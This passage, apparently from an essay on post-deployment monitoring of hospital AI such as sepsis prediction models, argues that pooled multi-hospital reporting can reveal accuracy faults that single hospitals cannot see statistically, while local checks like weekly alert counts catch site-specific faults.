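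The statistical part of this objection is sound. Suppose a hospital has 25 sepsis patients a year and its model normally flags 80% of them, or 20. If a fault lowers this to 70%, the model will flag 17 or 18. The standard deviation is 2, so the hospital could not distinguish the fault from chance. If 20 such hospitals pool their results, the total falls from 400 to 350 and the standard deviation is about 9, which makes the fault obvious.

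Pooling results is practical because many hospitals run the same products. In the survey, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their record system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*. These suppliers could collect the results, but they have a commercial interest in good ones. University researchers revealed how many cases Epic's sepsis model had missed. An independent body, like the one that collects radiotherapy reports in Britain, would be more credible than a supplier.

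Ren and colleagues call for a unified surveillance framework. Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to update the FDA every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use, and to check whether similar patients get similar results. They concede that a hospital's patients can change without the manufacturer knowing, so their proposal would work better if hospitals also reported outcomes. A voluntary scheme might attract mainly the hospitals that already monitor well, since after ten years fewer than a third of American radiotherapy facilities had joined RO-ILS.

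Pooling can also hide a local fault. If a changed code halves the number of flagged patients at one of the 20 hospitals, from 20 to 10, the total falls only from 400 to 390, which is well within ordinary variation. The same drop is five standard deviations in that hospital's own figures. A shared scheme should therefore send each hospital its own figures, and someone there has to read them.

A sensible division would leave small hospitals with the tasks that only they can do. They know when they change a code, a laboratory test or a protocol, and they can run a few saved test cases afterwards. They can also plot the number of alerts each week, which requires little expertise and no data on patient outcomes. The pooled scheme or the manufacturer can calculate the accuracy statistics. A hospital that can't manage even the local tasks can't reliably tell whether the software still works there,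 and should probably not let it influence treatment without another independent check.
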